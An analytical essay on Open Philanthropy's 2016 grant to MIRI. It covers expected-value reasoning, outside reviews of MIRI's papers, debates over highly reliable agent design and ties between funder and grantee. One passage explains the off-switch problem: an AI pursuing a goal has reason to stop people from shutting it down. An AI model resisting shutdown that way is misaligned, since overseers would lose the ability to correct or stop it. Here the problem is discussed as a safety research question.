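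Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's research might improve. MIRI had done full-time technical work only since 2013, and most of its researchers were recent hires. Its staff thought logical induction was more impressive than their earlier results, but Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could read a paper. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate work on the new machine learning agenda more highly. But only one recently hired researcher, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning, and MIRI might have less to offer in a field where many others were working.

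A third reason for the grant was that MIRI could increase the number and variety of AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI brought people into the field without drawing them away from the top AI labs, where it guessed they would do more good. MIRI's staff also considered catastrophe unusually likely and hard to prevent, and Open Philanthropy thought the field needed some people who concentrated on how standard approaches could go wrong. This reason depends much more on the kind of question MIRI asks than on how difficult its theorems were.

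The remaining five were about the organisation. MIRI had written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when it got very little attention. The technical advisers and the decision-makers, including those unimpressed by the papers, generally agreed that MIRI should receive some money in recognition of this. MIRI had also helped others, giving substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and to SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers. Open Philanthropy later funded both.

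Open Philanthropy also cited MIRI's shared values, especially its commitment to effective altruism, and its readiness to use money, since MIRI worked only on AI risk and had room to grow. Finally, the grant was partly payment for MIRI's time. GiveWell sometimes gave "participation grants" to charities that had gone through its evaluations, and MIRI's senior staff had put in several times the usual effort. Open Philanthropy said this would not justify the whole $500,000, but it expected to ask MIRI for much more of its time in future.

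But Open Philanthropy also believed MIRI could do harm. MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and Open Philanthropy thought this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Some were reluctant to work on AI safety because they feared being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff that posed similar risks, and thought more such damage was possible.

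### A worked example

Open Philanthropy did not publish a calculation. The numbers here are invented, and only show how the parts of the argument fit together.

Suppose a $500,000 grant to a strong academic is worth 1, while the same grant to MIRI has a 3 percent chance of producing research worth 20 and otherwise produces no valuable research. The expected value of MIRI's research is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so MIRI is the worse choice unless its other benefits, such as new researchers and advice to the funder, are worth at least 0.4. If the chance is 6 percent, the research has an expected value of 1.2, and MIRI is the better choice even without the other benefits.

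| Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value of the research | Other benefits needed to match the academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.0 | none |
| 6% | 20 | 1.2 | none |
| 3% | 40 | 1.2 | none |

The decision depends mainly on the chance of success. Each percentage point adds 0.2 to the expected value, so a funder who puts the chance at 6 percent when it is really 3 percent will think the research is a good buy when it is a poor one. Doubling the value of success has the same effect as doubling the chance, and that value is also a guess. If MIRI's manner does damage worth 0.2 and the other benefits are worth 0.4, the chance of success has to be at least 4 percent for the grant to be worthwhile.

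Open Philanthropy's own remarks place the grant near the second row of the table. It expected to give good academics about as much as it gave MIRI, but said this did not mean that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It said MIRI's other benefits contributed substantially to its overall value. In the terms of the example, the research was worth less than 1 and MIRI's other benefits made up the difference. So the grant depended less on an unlikely breakthrough than the phrase "hits-based" suggests, and the reviews could weaken the case for it without defeating it. But the case also depends on benefits that have little to do with a breakthrough, such as shared values and past services, and nobody quantified those either.

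### Why $500,000

A funder that cares only about expected value should keep giving until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. To extend the example, suppose each $500,000 a year adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success, up to the $1.5 million a year that MIRI could use. Most of the other benefits do not grow with the grant. MIRI had already done its early work on alignment, and a larger reward would not make that work more valuable. The first $500,000 is worth 0.6 for the chance of success plus 0.4 for the other benefits, which equals the value of the grant to the academic. Each further $500,000 is worth only about 0.6, so the funder should stop at $500,000. If each $500,000 added 6 percentage points instead, it would be worth at least 1.2, and the funder should give the full $1.5 million. If it added 3 points but the other benefits were worth only 0.2, the first $500,000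 would be worth 0.8, and the funder should give nothing.

Small changes in the guesses thus lead to any grant size from nothing to $1.5 million, the range Open Philanthropy considered arguable. On this view, $500,000 was a reasonable choice for a funder who thought the research alone fell somewhat short.

Open Philanthropy said instead that this sum best signalled its attitude to MIRI. When it renewed the grant in 2017, it added that a large grant in 2016 might have signalled more support than was warranted, because it had made few other grants in the field. The signal mattered because MIRI depended on hundreds of smaller donors, who might follow a big funder's lead, and because academics wary of MIRI might have judged the whole programme by the grant. MIRI (2016) seems to have understood this, since it told its supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and that the reviews were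 "generally negative".

However, Open Philanthropy had a much better way to signal its attitude: the long account of its reservations that it published with the grant, which it could have attached to a grant of any size. If MIRI deserved $1.5 million a year on expected value, holding back two-thirds to avoid a misunderstanding sacrificed much of that value. Karnofsky had also warned in his essay that compromises among people with very different views tend to be defensible but seldom extraordinary. A figure near the middle of the range, chosen to express mixed feelings, looks much like such a compromise.

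The better argument for a modest sum is that Open Philanthropy was about to learn more. MIRI was writing up logical induction and had barely started on its machine learning agenda. A funder who expects good evidence soon loses little by starting small and increasing the grant later. Open Philanthropy said that it would probably increase its support if a strong case for the research emerged, and that it was unlikely to continue for more than two or three years without one.

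### Paying for past work

Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's past contributions among its reasons for the grant, arguing that an organisation that had done good in ways nobody predicted might do so again. This is a reasonable argument, but MIRI had earned that credit mostly by writing for the public, whereas the new money would mostly pay for mathematics, the part of its work that had failed to impress the reviewers. Early insight into a problem may well go with a talent for solving it, but MIRI's papers were the best available test of that talent, and they were not encouraging.

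If funders reward people who worked on a neglected problem before it was popular, others may also be more willing to start early. The participation payment similarly encourages charities to let outsiders examine their work by offsetting some of the cost. Karnofsky had complained in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors who rely on rough expected-value formulas give charities no reason to be open. He thought charities would pick the cause with the highest estimate and hide the details.

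Both arguments support giving MIRI some funding, but neither is a reason to give more if a breakthrough is more likely, so they support a limited grant better than a large one.

### Whether the argument rules anyone out

Any applicant can say that their work might turn out to be extremely valuable, and Karnofsky had raised this objection himself. In the 2011 essay he described people who thought that charities trying to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Karnofsky thought they were making the basic mistake of treating a rough guess as if it were as good as a careful estimate. By the same logic, a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars would be a better choice than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75.

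His remedy was to combine each estimate with what experience suggests about similar things. The mathematics came from Amodei, who later became one of the technical advisers on the MIRI grant. Suppose experience leads you to expect actions to be worth about 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone offers an action with an estimated value of X. If the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X, the corrected expected value is X/(X² + 1). This gives 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for 10 and about 0.01 for 100, so the more extravagant a rough claim is, the less it should count.

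This seems to defeat the case for the bet on MIRI, since the value of 20 in the example is that sort of rough claim. But the formula assumes that the value of actions follows a bell curve, on which a result ten standard deviations above the average practically never happens. *Hits-based Giving* takes huge successes to be more common, and holds that a few of them account for much of the good that philanthropy does. If that is right, a large claim is less suspicious and needs a smaller correction. MIRI's supporters also did not have to rely on a minute probability, since a chance of a few percent would be enough.

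MIRI met several of Karnofsky's other conditions that a typical applicant with a grand promise would fail. Few people worked full-time on AI risk in 2016, and hardly any organisation had done so for as long as MIRI. It also had some expert support, since Christiano, who knew the subject best, was relatively optimistic.

Open Philanthropy's doubt about its own assessment is a more troubling reason for giving. Karnofsky held that no field had the relevant expertise on AI risk, a view repeated on Open Philanthropy's blog. This is a fair reason not to treat eight academics' opinions on whether MIRI's work mattered as conclusive. But it also makes a negative verdict easier to discount, which most helps the applicants whose work is hardest to assess. A funder who reasons this way needs to decide when it will stop giving the benefit of the doubt. Open Philanthropy did so by warning that its support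 would probably end in two or three years unless the case improved.

### Measuring how often such bets succeed

At the 2017 event, an audience member asked Karnofsky whether hits-based giving had a better record than giving to charities with proven results. According to GiveWell's transcript, he said he didn't know, and that one reason for trying it was to find out. He didn't think anyone could work out the return on past bets, because it was "too hard to find all the things that didn't work".

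In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Hurford proposed a way to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Hurford worried about survivorship bias, since people remember the famous successes and forget the rest. A funder who chose badly among risky projects would in effect be giving at random, and might do worse than one who supported the best proven charity. One idea was to take the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, add up the good done by their greatest successes and divide it by everything they had spent.

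By March 2017 a volunteer had taken on the project, and Hurford and a colleague had a more detailed plan. From the twenty largest funders of foreign aid, including government agencies, they would pick five that made risky bets and five that relied on evidence, then compare four grants from each. They would rank the forty grants without knowing which funder had made them. In August 2017 Hurford reported that the project was not feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records usually began after 2000.

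Open Philanthropy could at least check its own predictions. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, a few months before the MIRI grant. Its published account of that grant contains no such forecast, only a "strong chance" of renewal. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that by March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Events they gave a 60 percent chance happened roughly 60 percent of the time, but little more than half of those they rated above 90 percent came true.

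They were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast, was 0.217. Someone who always said 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. Luke Muehlhauser, a former MIRI director who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, suspected this was partly because staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto also warned that the person who made a prediction usually scored it too.

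The most relevant result for MIRI is that 12 percent of the events to which staff gave a chance of 10 percent or less happened, while their average forecast for those events was 6 percent. An error of that size is enough to reverse the decision in the worked example. Here the staff were too pessimistic, but the events were mostly ordinary, such as whether a grantee would hire staff or win a pledge from a company. Only 13 percent of all the predictions were made four or more years ahead. They provide very little evidence about the chance that a mathematical theory will one day make advanced AI safer.

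Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, has since become more demanding. In *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the 2016 essay, it suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", and does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. MIRI would have struggled to meet that standard in 2016, when its staff and most of the reviewers could not agree on what counted as progress. But this was not the funder's standard at the time, and the original essay did not include it.

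### Boldness and arrogance

Karnofsky admitted that hits-based giving would often look arrogant, and that there was a real risk it would be. He suggested that an arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions on little information, and is willing to deceive or coerce people for the cause. A bold funder, in his view, can be excited about an idea while being open about having doubts, works hard to understand the case against it, and behaves decently.

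Open Philanthropy stated its doubts publicly, which counts in favor of the MIRI grant. It published reservations that it described as strong, and it said that its negative view of the research agenda was tentative. Karnofsky also wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind about AI risk and effective altruism.

The grant also does well on effort. Few funders would commission eight outside reviewers and spend 100 hours of a program officer's time on a $500,000 grant, and the reviews were the main reason Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant. But the essay's conditions for a good bet include a deep understanding of the work, and Open Philanthropy admitted that even after this effort it was not confident it fully understood MIRI's research.

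Open Philanthropy's record on honesty is good, with one exception. It published every outside review of the finished papers, let MIRI's staff read its account before publication, and linked to MIRI's replies. But it left out the details of its reasoning on the two central questions of how relevant the Agent Foundations agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made. It promised to add them later, and the promise was still on the page in April 2024. Readers can see the arguments of the advisers who allowed publication, but not how Open Philanthropy weighed them, so they cannot judge whether its odds were sensible.

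## The case that the reviews could not measure MIRI's work

MIRI's staff thought their research was going well and did not consider it a long shot, but they doubted that Open Philanthropy's reviewers would be able to tell. They thought most of its value lay in choosing the right problems and stating them clearly, and that outsiders with little time would have trouble seeing this. They made this argument before the reviews began, so it was not an excuse for bad results.

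### What counts as progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in an email. MIRI shared parts of it with the funder in advance, and Soares (2016) printed excerpts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Yudkowsky's example was an off switch. People joke that they want AIs to have one but that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it. The underlying problem is real, because a machine that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if someone turns it off, and so has a reason to stop them. One possible solution is "utility indifference", which means adjusting the machine's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone uses the switch.

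Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to do this, but Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein found that it failed completely. Yudkowsky still considered the proposal a lot of progress, because a student who has seen it fail knows that there is an open problem. He expected researchers to solve the problem first for a machine with unlimited computing power, and much later for real machines. Meanwhile, much of the benefit to the world would come from getting more people past the joke, which takes no difficult mathematics.

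For the same reason, he distrusted results that looked hard. He wrote that when MIRI produced a hard-looking proof, it was "flailing around" in a subject it did not yet understand. He thought the techniques that end up in a safe AI would probably have simple cores that take three paragraphs to explain, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

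If Yudkowsky was right, one of the main questions put to the external reviewers was misleading. They had to estimate how long someone else would need to derive a paper's results, but on his view a short time would not count against the paper. However, a reviewer would also think "I could have thought of that" about a trivial idea. Yudkowsky compared the ideas he hoped for to causal models, a simple concept about which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proved many clever things. Other researchers' use of causal models showed that the concept was valuable, but in 2016 few people outside MIRI's circle were using its theory.

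The reviewers considered more than difficulty, since Open Philanthropy's form also asked them how much each paper taught about good reasoning and whether it might lead to further insights. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* wrote that its value would have to come from conceptual insight and was not optimistic about finding any.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician who gave his annual donation to MIRI that year, complained publicly that comparing its output to a graduate student's undervalued the work of framing problems. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the technical advisers, replied that he and other reviewers cared a lot about theory-building, and pointed to reviews that questioned whether MIRI's definitions were the right ones. Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this and concluded that he and Open Philanthropy interpreted MIRI's unclear explanations differently. He gave MIRI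 the benefit of the doubt, while Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI could not explain the value of its work, the work might not have much value.

### Soares's predictions

To help Open Philanthropy interpret the reviews, Nick Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them before anyone had seen them. Nate Soares replied with percentages, warning that he had not thought about them very hard. The table compares his forecasts for the external reviewers with what they thought.

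| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviewers' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two reviewers, both critical; one found gaps in the main proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Two reviewers; opinion on the paper was very mixed |
| *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One reviewer, strongly favourable |

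He was about right on how favorable the reviews would be overall. If his figures apply to each reviewer separately, he expected 1.16 good reviews out of seven, and there was one clearly good review and perhaps another, for *Optimal Predictors*. He also foresaw many of the complaints. He thought most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* would find the mathematics correct but not quite see what problem it was meant to solve. He expected reviewers of the paper on delayed answers to object that it ignored standard simplifications, as one did.

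But the reflection paper got the best review, though Soares had given it a 10 percent chance of a good one. He had expected most outsiders not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem, but its reviewer understood it in detail. Soares also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, apart from typos. One reviewer found that the central proof did not establish the theorem, and MIRI had to add the missing steps.

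These two misses weaken MIRI's argument, since in both cases an outsider with the right training saw more than Soares expected. But the reflection paper belonged to an established field with its own specialists. Logical uncertainty had almost none, and one reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of nobody doing anything quite like it. So MIRI's argument is more plausible for the papers on logical uncertainty.

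Soares expected the technical advisers to be more favorable, at least about progress on MIRI's own agenda. He gave them a 45 percent chance of calling *Inductive Coherence* good progress on that agenda, and a 50 percent chance for the reflection paper. His estimates for good progress on AI risk were only 20 and 15 percent. The advisers' view of the reflection paper fit this pattern, since both saw it as a step towards solving a problem they doubted would matter. But after all the reviews, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's progress on its own agenda had also been limited.

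### How much a lukewarm review tells

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a donor could learn very little about MIRI's progress from lukewarm reviews.

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and that reviews would be lukewarm 80 percent of the time whether or not it has. In 100 such cases, MIRI would have made progress in 30, and 24 of those would get lukewarm reviews. Of the 70 cases without progress, 56 would also get lukewarm reviews. The chance of real progress after lukewarm reviews is therefore 24 out of 80, which is still 30 percent. The table, whose numbers are all invented, shows what changes if reviewers can sometimes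 recognise progress.

| Lukewarm reviews if MIRI has made progress | Lukewarm reviews if it has not | Donor's estimate of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 21% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% |

Soares's forecasts cannot show which row is right, because he was predicting reviews of work he believed in. To use the forecasts as evidence, Open Philanthropy would also have needed to know what reviewers would think of worthless work.

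Suppose, as a rough guess, that a worthless paper gets a bad review 60 percent of the time, and that Soares's figure of 35 percent is right for a good one. Two independent bad reviews would then be about a third as likely for a good paper as for a worthless one. For the paper on delays, they would lower a 30 percent estimate that the paper is good to about 13 percent. Soares had conceded that this paper added little on its own.

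If reviewers cannot recognise progress at all, good reviews would have meant as little as lukewarm ones. And if none of the specialists, the advisers interested in AI safety or the program officer with 100 hours to spend could tell whether the research was going well, a donor could only trust MIRI's judgement or wait. Beckstead had invited MIRI to suggest a better test if it thought the reviews were a waste of time, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as long conversations with MIRI's staff. Soares hoped that judging MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them. That is a reasonable test, but a funder deciding in 2016 could not use it.

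### The dispute over the papers

Gregory Lewis, who had been publicly disappointed in MIRI's lack of concrete achievements since 2012, pressed this point in an online discussion among effective altruists during MIRI's 2016 fundraiser. He thought it sensible to support a variety of approaches to AI risk, so the reviewers' doubts about relevance troubled him less than their low opinion of the work itself. MIRI spent about $2 million a year but had few academic publications, endorsements or collaborations. He found it hard to believe that experts could not appreciate the research without long talks with MIRI, especially as some people involved in the evaluation had worked with MIRI before.

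Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, replied that a nonprofit could work on problems that did not suit companies seeking profit or academics needing to publish, and that it would lose this advantage by copying academic incentives. MIRI still planned to publish more in leading venues. Bensinger also complained that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI had sent that was written for academic publication.

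This was *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein, about a puzzle in game theory. Players who learn about one another can go badly wrong unless each starts by giving some probability, the "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. That is hard to arrange when the players are all predicting one another. The paper, which a well-regarded AI conference had accepted, describes a large class of strategies that meets the condition. Soares had told Beckstead that outside reviewers had at least a 40 percent chance of calling the paper good, a higher chance than he gave any other.

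Soares had counted the two papers on logical uncertainty as a single result, which left room for this paper among MIRI's five. Open Philanthropy counted them separately and left this paper out. According to Soares, it did not meet other criteria the funder had set. One likely reason is that it relied on a tool Fallenstein and Taylor had developed with Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid reviewing his collaborations with MIRI.

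In a longer reply to Lewis, Soares agreed that the results in both papers on logical uncertainty were easy to get once someone had thought of looking for them, and said the proof in the one on delays had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was Scott Garrabrant's earlier work. Garrabrant had started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which breaks down when it has to reason about agents like itself. From this failure he had worked out the two abilities that the papers describe, and then noticed that the obvious methods for achieving them conflict. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged the step from these ideas to a formal proof, because it is much harder to judge afterwards how difficult an idea was to have.

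Lewis disagreed. He asked why MIRI, knowing that people doubted its technical quality, had not sent the papers that were best by academic standards. He thought it more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track, or not doing much good research, than that everyone had failed to understand it. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, and argued that blaming the reviewers' lack of understanding made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

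Soares said there had been a misunderstanding. When he gave the paper on delays an 8 percent chance of a good review, he meant to warn Beckstead that the papers themselves were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He believed Open Philanthropy thought he was warning only about the external reviewers, so both sides were surprised by how much the advisers' reviews mattered. MIRI also had only about ten papers to choose from that were on its research agendas and dated from the relevant 15 months. If the aim had been to impress reviewers, he would have replaced the two papers on logical uncertainty with the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs.

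Soares also blamed himself for some of Daniel Dewey's difficulties. In their early discussions he had tried to answer questions about which specific failure each piece of theory would prevent, instead of explaining that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote up what he had understood, which was often quite different from what Soares had meant. Soares accepted that a cautious donor would be right to wait for clearer results.

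Soares's account makes the selection of papers look unlucky, and a better sample would probably have raised the reviewers' opinion of MIRI's technical skill. It would have done less to persuade the advisers that the work was relevant, since most of them doubted this for reasons that had little to do with any one paper. Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost to Carl Shulman, who had him give the money to MIRI.

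### Dewey's reasons for doubt

In 2017 Dewey published an essay on highly reliable agent design, the part of MIRI's programme that all the reviewed papers came from. The essay contains the most complete technical reasoning that anyone at Open Philanthropy made public, though Dewey stressed that it was not final and that parts of it would probably prove wrong.

Dewey had often come away from talks with MIRI without a clear argument for the work, so he wrote down the best one he could. On that argument, advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and at some point people may no longer be able to step in and correct it. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how a machine should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic. So they should work out that account first, as a kind of basic science. Dewey accepted that the existing theories were unsatisfying and that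 some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted whether MIRI's kind of theory would help.

He put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at about 25 percent. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind, built up from axioms, had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest precedent, AIXI, had been at most a source of inspiration. A perfect reasoner might take too much computation to approximate, or the concepts in the theory might not match the way real systems work.

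The lack of supporters among AI researchers also counted against the work. He considered whether MIRI's outsider status and odd way of writing had put them off. He thought something similar had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), though he was fairly sure it was a major advance. But the reviewers for the 2016 grant had mostly described MIRI's aims accurately and thoughtfully, which they would have been less likely to do if they were reacting to style. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as giving machines the right goals and making them accept correction, had also attracted prominent researchers. This second argument is strong because MIRI's manner and reputation were the same for those topics.

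Given both doubts, Dewey gave the theory a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured and researchers did little other work on alignment. He then took other work into account. The approach he found most promising, based largely on Christiano's writing, was to train machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A disastrous decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, and the machine could check with people when it was unsure. He was about 75 percent confident that this sort of research was a better prospect, which lowered his estimate for MIRI's theory to about 10 percent.

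He did not explain the arithmetic. Multiplying 20 percent by the remaining 25 percent would give 5 percent. His higher figure makes sense if the theory is most likely to be useful when learning from people fails. He did write that serious problems with that approach would make him more optimistic about MIRI's.

A 10 percent chance was still enough for him to want some of this work to continue. Few other funders would pay for it, and MIRI's staff had a good record of thinking about AI risk. He thought it would be wrong to put the chance that they were right as low as 1 percent. But the work did little to bring new researchers into the field, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep testing the idea, so he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

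### Replies to Dewey

Soares thought Dewey's summary of the argument was decent but disputed the standard for useful theory. He compared a good theory of reasoning to probability theory, which helps researchers choose and justify machine learning methods even though no real system follows it exactly. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using. He also gave an example of an early design choice that caused lasting trouble. In the 1970s the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later.

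Kaj Sotala offered an example closer to what Dewey had asked for. When several processes in a computer share data, they can corrupt it or wait for one another forever. Engineers use a branch of logic to state exactly how the processes should behave, then design the program to match. The logic describes only part of the system, but that part is easy to get wrong. MIRI's theory might help in the same limited way.

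Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, objected to the comparison with Christiano's approach, which he suspected looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano agreed that the worry was reasonable, but he was already writing code for his proposal, which made it easier to criticise. He also expected MIRI to face many of the same problems. For instance, a theoretically ideal learner could also be unreliable in situations unlike those it had learned from. Dewey added that even with only Christiano arguing for his approach, he found the case for it more solid than the case for MIRI's theory.

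A later analysis suggests that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, found four separate arguments for this research:

- It produces some useful insights along the way, whatever its value compared with other work.
- It makes researchers less confused about reasoning and agency, without which they have little hope of aligning AI.
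- It will lead to a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned machine from the ground up.
- It will lead to a theory precise enough to predict what any machine will do, however its makers built it.

Most of Dewey's objections to the theory apply to the last two arguments, which need a precise theory that works on real systems. MIRI's researchers mostly made the argument about confusion, and Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky's 2016 email as an example. The best reply to Dewey is that a theory can clear up confusion without being complete or practical to compute. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an imprecise theory cannot support the long chain of steps from an idea about reasoning to a safe machine. Others pointed out that experiments with real systems also reduce confusion.

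This reply does not undermine Dewey's comparison with other approaches. Rice and Manheim conclude that the research deserves priority only if work on machine learning safety is unlikely to succeed, and Dewey thought that work was more promising. Rice and Manheim also found that, six years after the grant, researchers still disagreed about how the theory was supposed to make AI safer. Progress towards a goal is hard to measure when its supporters describe it in several ways, and MIRI was partly responsible for that.

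### Who was qualified to judge

No reviewer was in a good position to judge both whether a problem mattered and how good the solution was. The external reviewers could judge solutions in their own fields, but one who read *Inductive Coherence* could not judge how hard it had been to produce. The technical advisers knew more about AI safety and could judge whether a problem mattered, but the two who read the reflection paper wrote in their published reviews that they were not well qualified to assess its technical merit.

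Dai also noticed that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. He listed people outside MIRI who knew its research well, but they were hardly independent. Vadim Kosoy had written one of the papers under review, Abram Demski had co-written another, and Demski and two others on the list had joined MIRI by 2017. The people who understood this unusual research best had mostly studied it because they already thought it was worthwhile.

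Christiano was the closest to an exception. He had thought about these subjects longer than any other adviser and was the most favourable, as we would expect if MIRI's argument were correct. His earlier work with MIRI might have made him sympathetic, but he had since turned to an approach based on machine learning, and he was competing with MIRI's ideas as much as defending them. Open Philanthropy was right to treat his opinion as a reason to doubt the general verdict.

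But Christiano's optimism was only relative. The adviser who was sceptical that the reflection problem would matter in practice cited Christiano's published view in support. Christiano also spent his time on a different approach, which suggests that he did not think MIRI's was the best available. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and remained doubtful after his 100 hours, so longer acquaintance with the subject did not make everyone more favourable. The other three advisers provide weaker evidence of this, because MIRI had not talked much with them about the reasoning behind its agenda. Christiano's opinion is good evidence that the research deserved some support, but it does not show that sceptics would have changed their minds if they had studied it for longer.

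The best evidence that the 2016 reviewers had missed something came a year later. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. Logical induction was the only one of the five results that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. Those reviews took place a few months too early to include it, though it was MIRI's best work. Once there was a paper to read, a qualified outsider could see its value.

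## The case that the grant favoured insiders

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, such as MIRI's commitment to effective altruism, would be hard for an outside organisation to match. A sceptic could conclude that MIRI got the grant because it was an insider.

### Influence and favouritism

The suspicion that the grant favoured insiders combines two claims. The first is that ties between Open Philanthropy and MIRI influenced the decision. To support it, a critic has to show that people with ties to MIRI took part and that some of the reasoning depended on those ties. The second is that an equally good applicant without ties would have received less, or nothing. Only the second claim amounts to insider favouritism, and proving it requires a comparison with an outsider whose research, reviews and other services were about as good as MIRI's and whom Open Philanthropy treated worse.

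Familiarity can affect a choice without making it unfair. A manager who has worked with a job candidate for years knows things that no interview would reveal, and that knowledge affects the choice. The choice is unfair only if a stranger who showed the same qualities in another way would still be rejected.

A slight bias can matter when a decision is close. In the earlier example, MIRI's other benefits, worth 0.4, were just enough to bring it level with a good academic. If 0.1 of that is the comfort of dealing with familiar people, an otherwise identical organisation of strangers would total 0.9 and fall short. The same bias would not have changed the decision if MIRI's research had been worth 2. Open Philanthropy found it hard to settle on a sum for MIRI, so a small bias could have changed the outcome.

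### The ties on record

Besides sharing ties to effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and MIRI had talked informally for years. According to Open Philanthropy, those conversations contributed to its decision to investigate the risks of advanced AI and later to make them a focus area. MIRI therefore helped to interest the funder in the field in which it then received a grant. Charities often try to do this, and it is not improper, but a newcomer who applied in 2016 could not have had the same standing.

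Among the people involved, Christiano had collaborated with MIRI's researchers, and Dewey had worked with MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former head, had also joined Open Philanthropy by the time of the grant. Open Philanthropy does not name him among the investigators or the people whose opinions its account represents, so nothing on record shows that he helped decide on the grant.

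The page about the grant has no section on relationships today, but it almost certainly once had one. In August 2017 riceissa (2017), who was working with a public database of donations, posted tables of the relationships that Open Philanthropy had disclosed. For MIRI's 2016 grant, they list six people on the funder's side (Beckstead, Dewey, Christiano, Steinhardt, Muehlhauser and Helen Toner, who also worked for Open Philanthropy) and a seventh entry with no name. The tables do not describe the ties, which could be anything from a past collaboration to a close friendship.

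Two of the three people whose opinions Open Philanthropy's account mainly represents are on that list, as are two of the four technical advisers. Karnofsky, Amodei and Olah are not. Karnofsky and Amodei were acquainted with MIRI, so their absence suggests that the staff who wrote the disclosures distinguished professional acquaintance from ties that readers should know about.

Only 26 of the 202 Open Philanthropy grants in a second table by riceissa (2017) came with such a disclosure, but about half of the grants on AI risk did. Few people worked on AI risk, and many of them had belonged to the same circles for years.

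### The policy on conflicts of interest

Karnofsky had defended such ties four months earlier in *Hits-based Giving*. He declined to strictly follow the usual rule against conflicts of interest and "echo chambers", groups whose members reinforce one another's views. Open Philanthropy deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields, so its program officers were sometimes friends with the people best suited to advise it or receive its money. Staff who chose between causes, as Karnofsky did, had many friends among effective altruists. He admitted that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it", and that the risk of poor judgement was then much higher.

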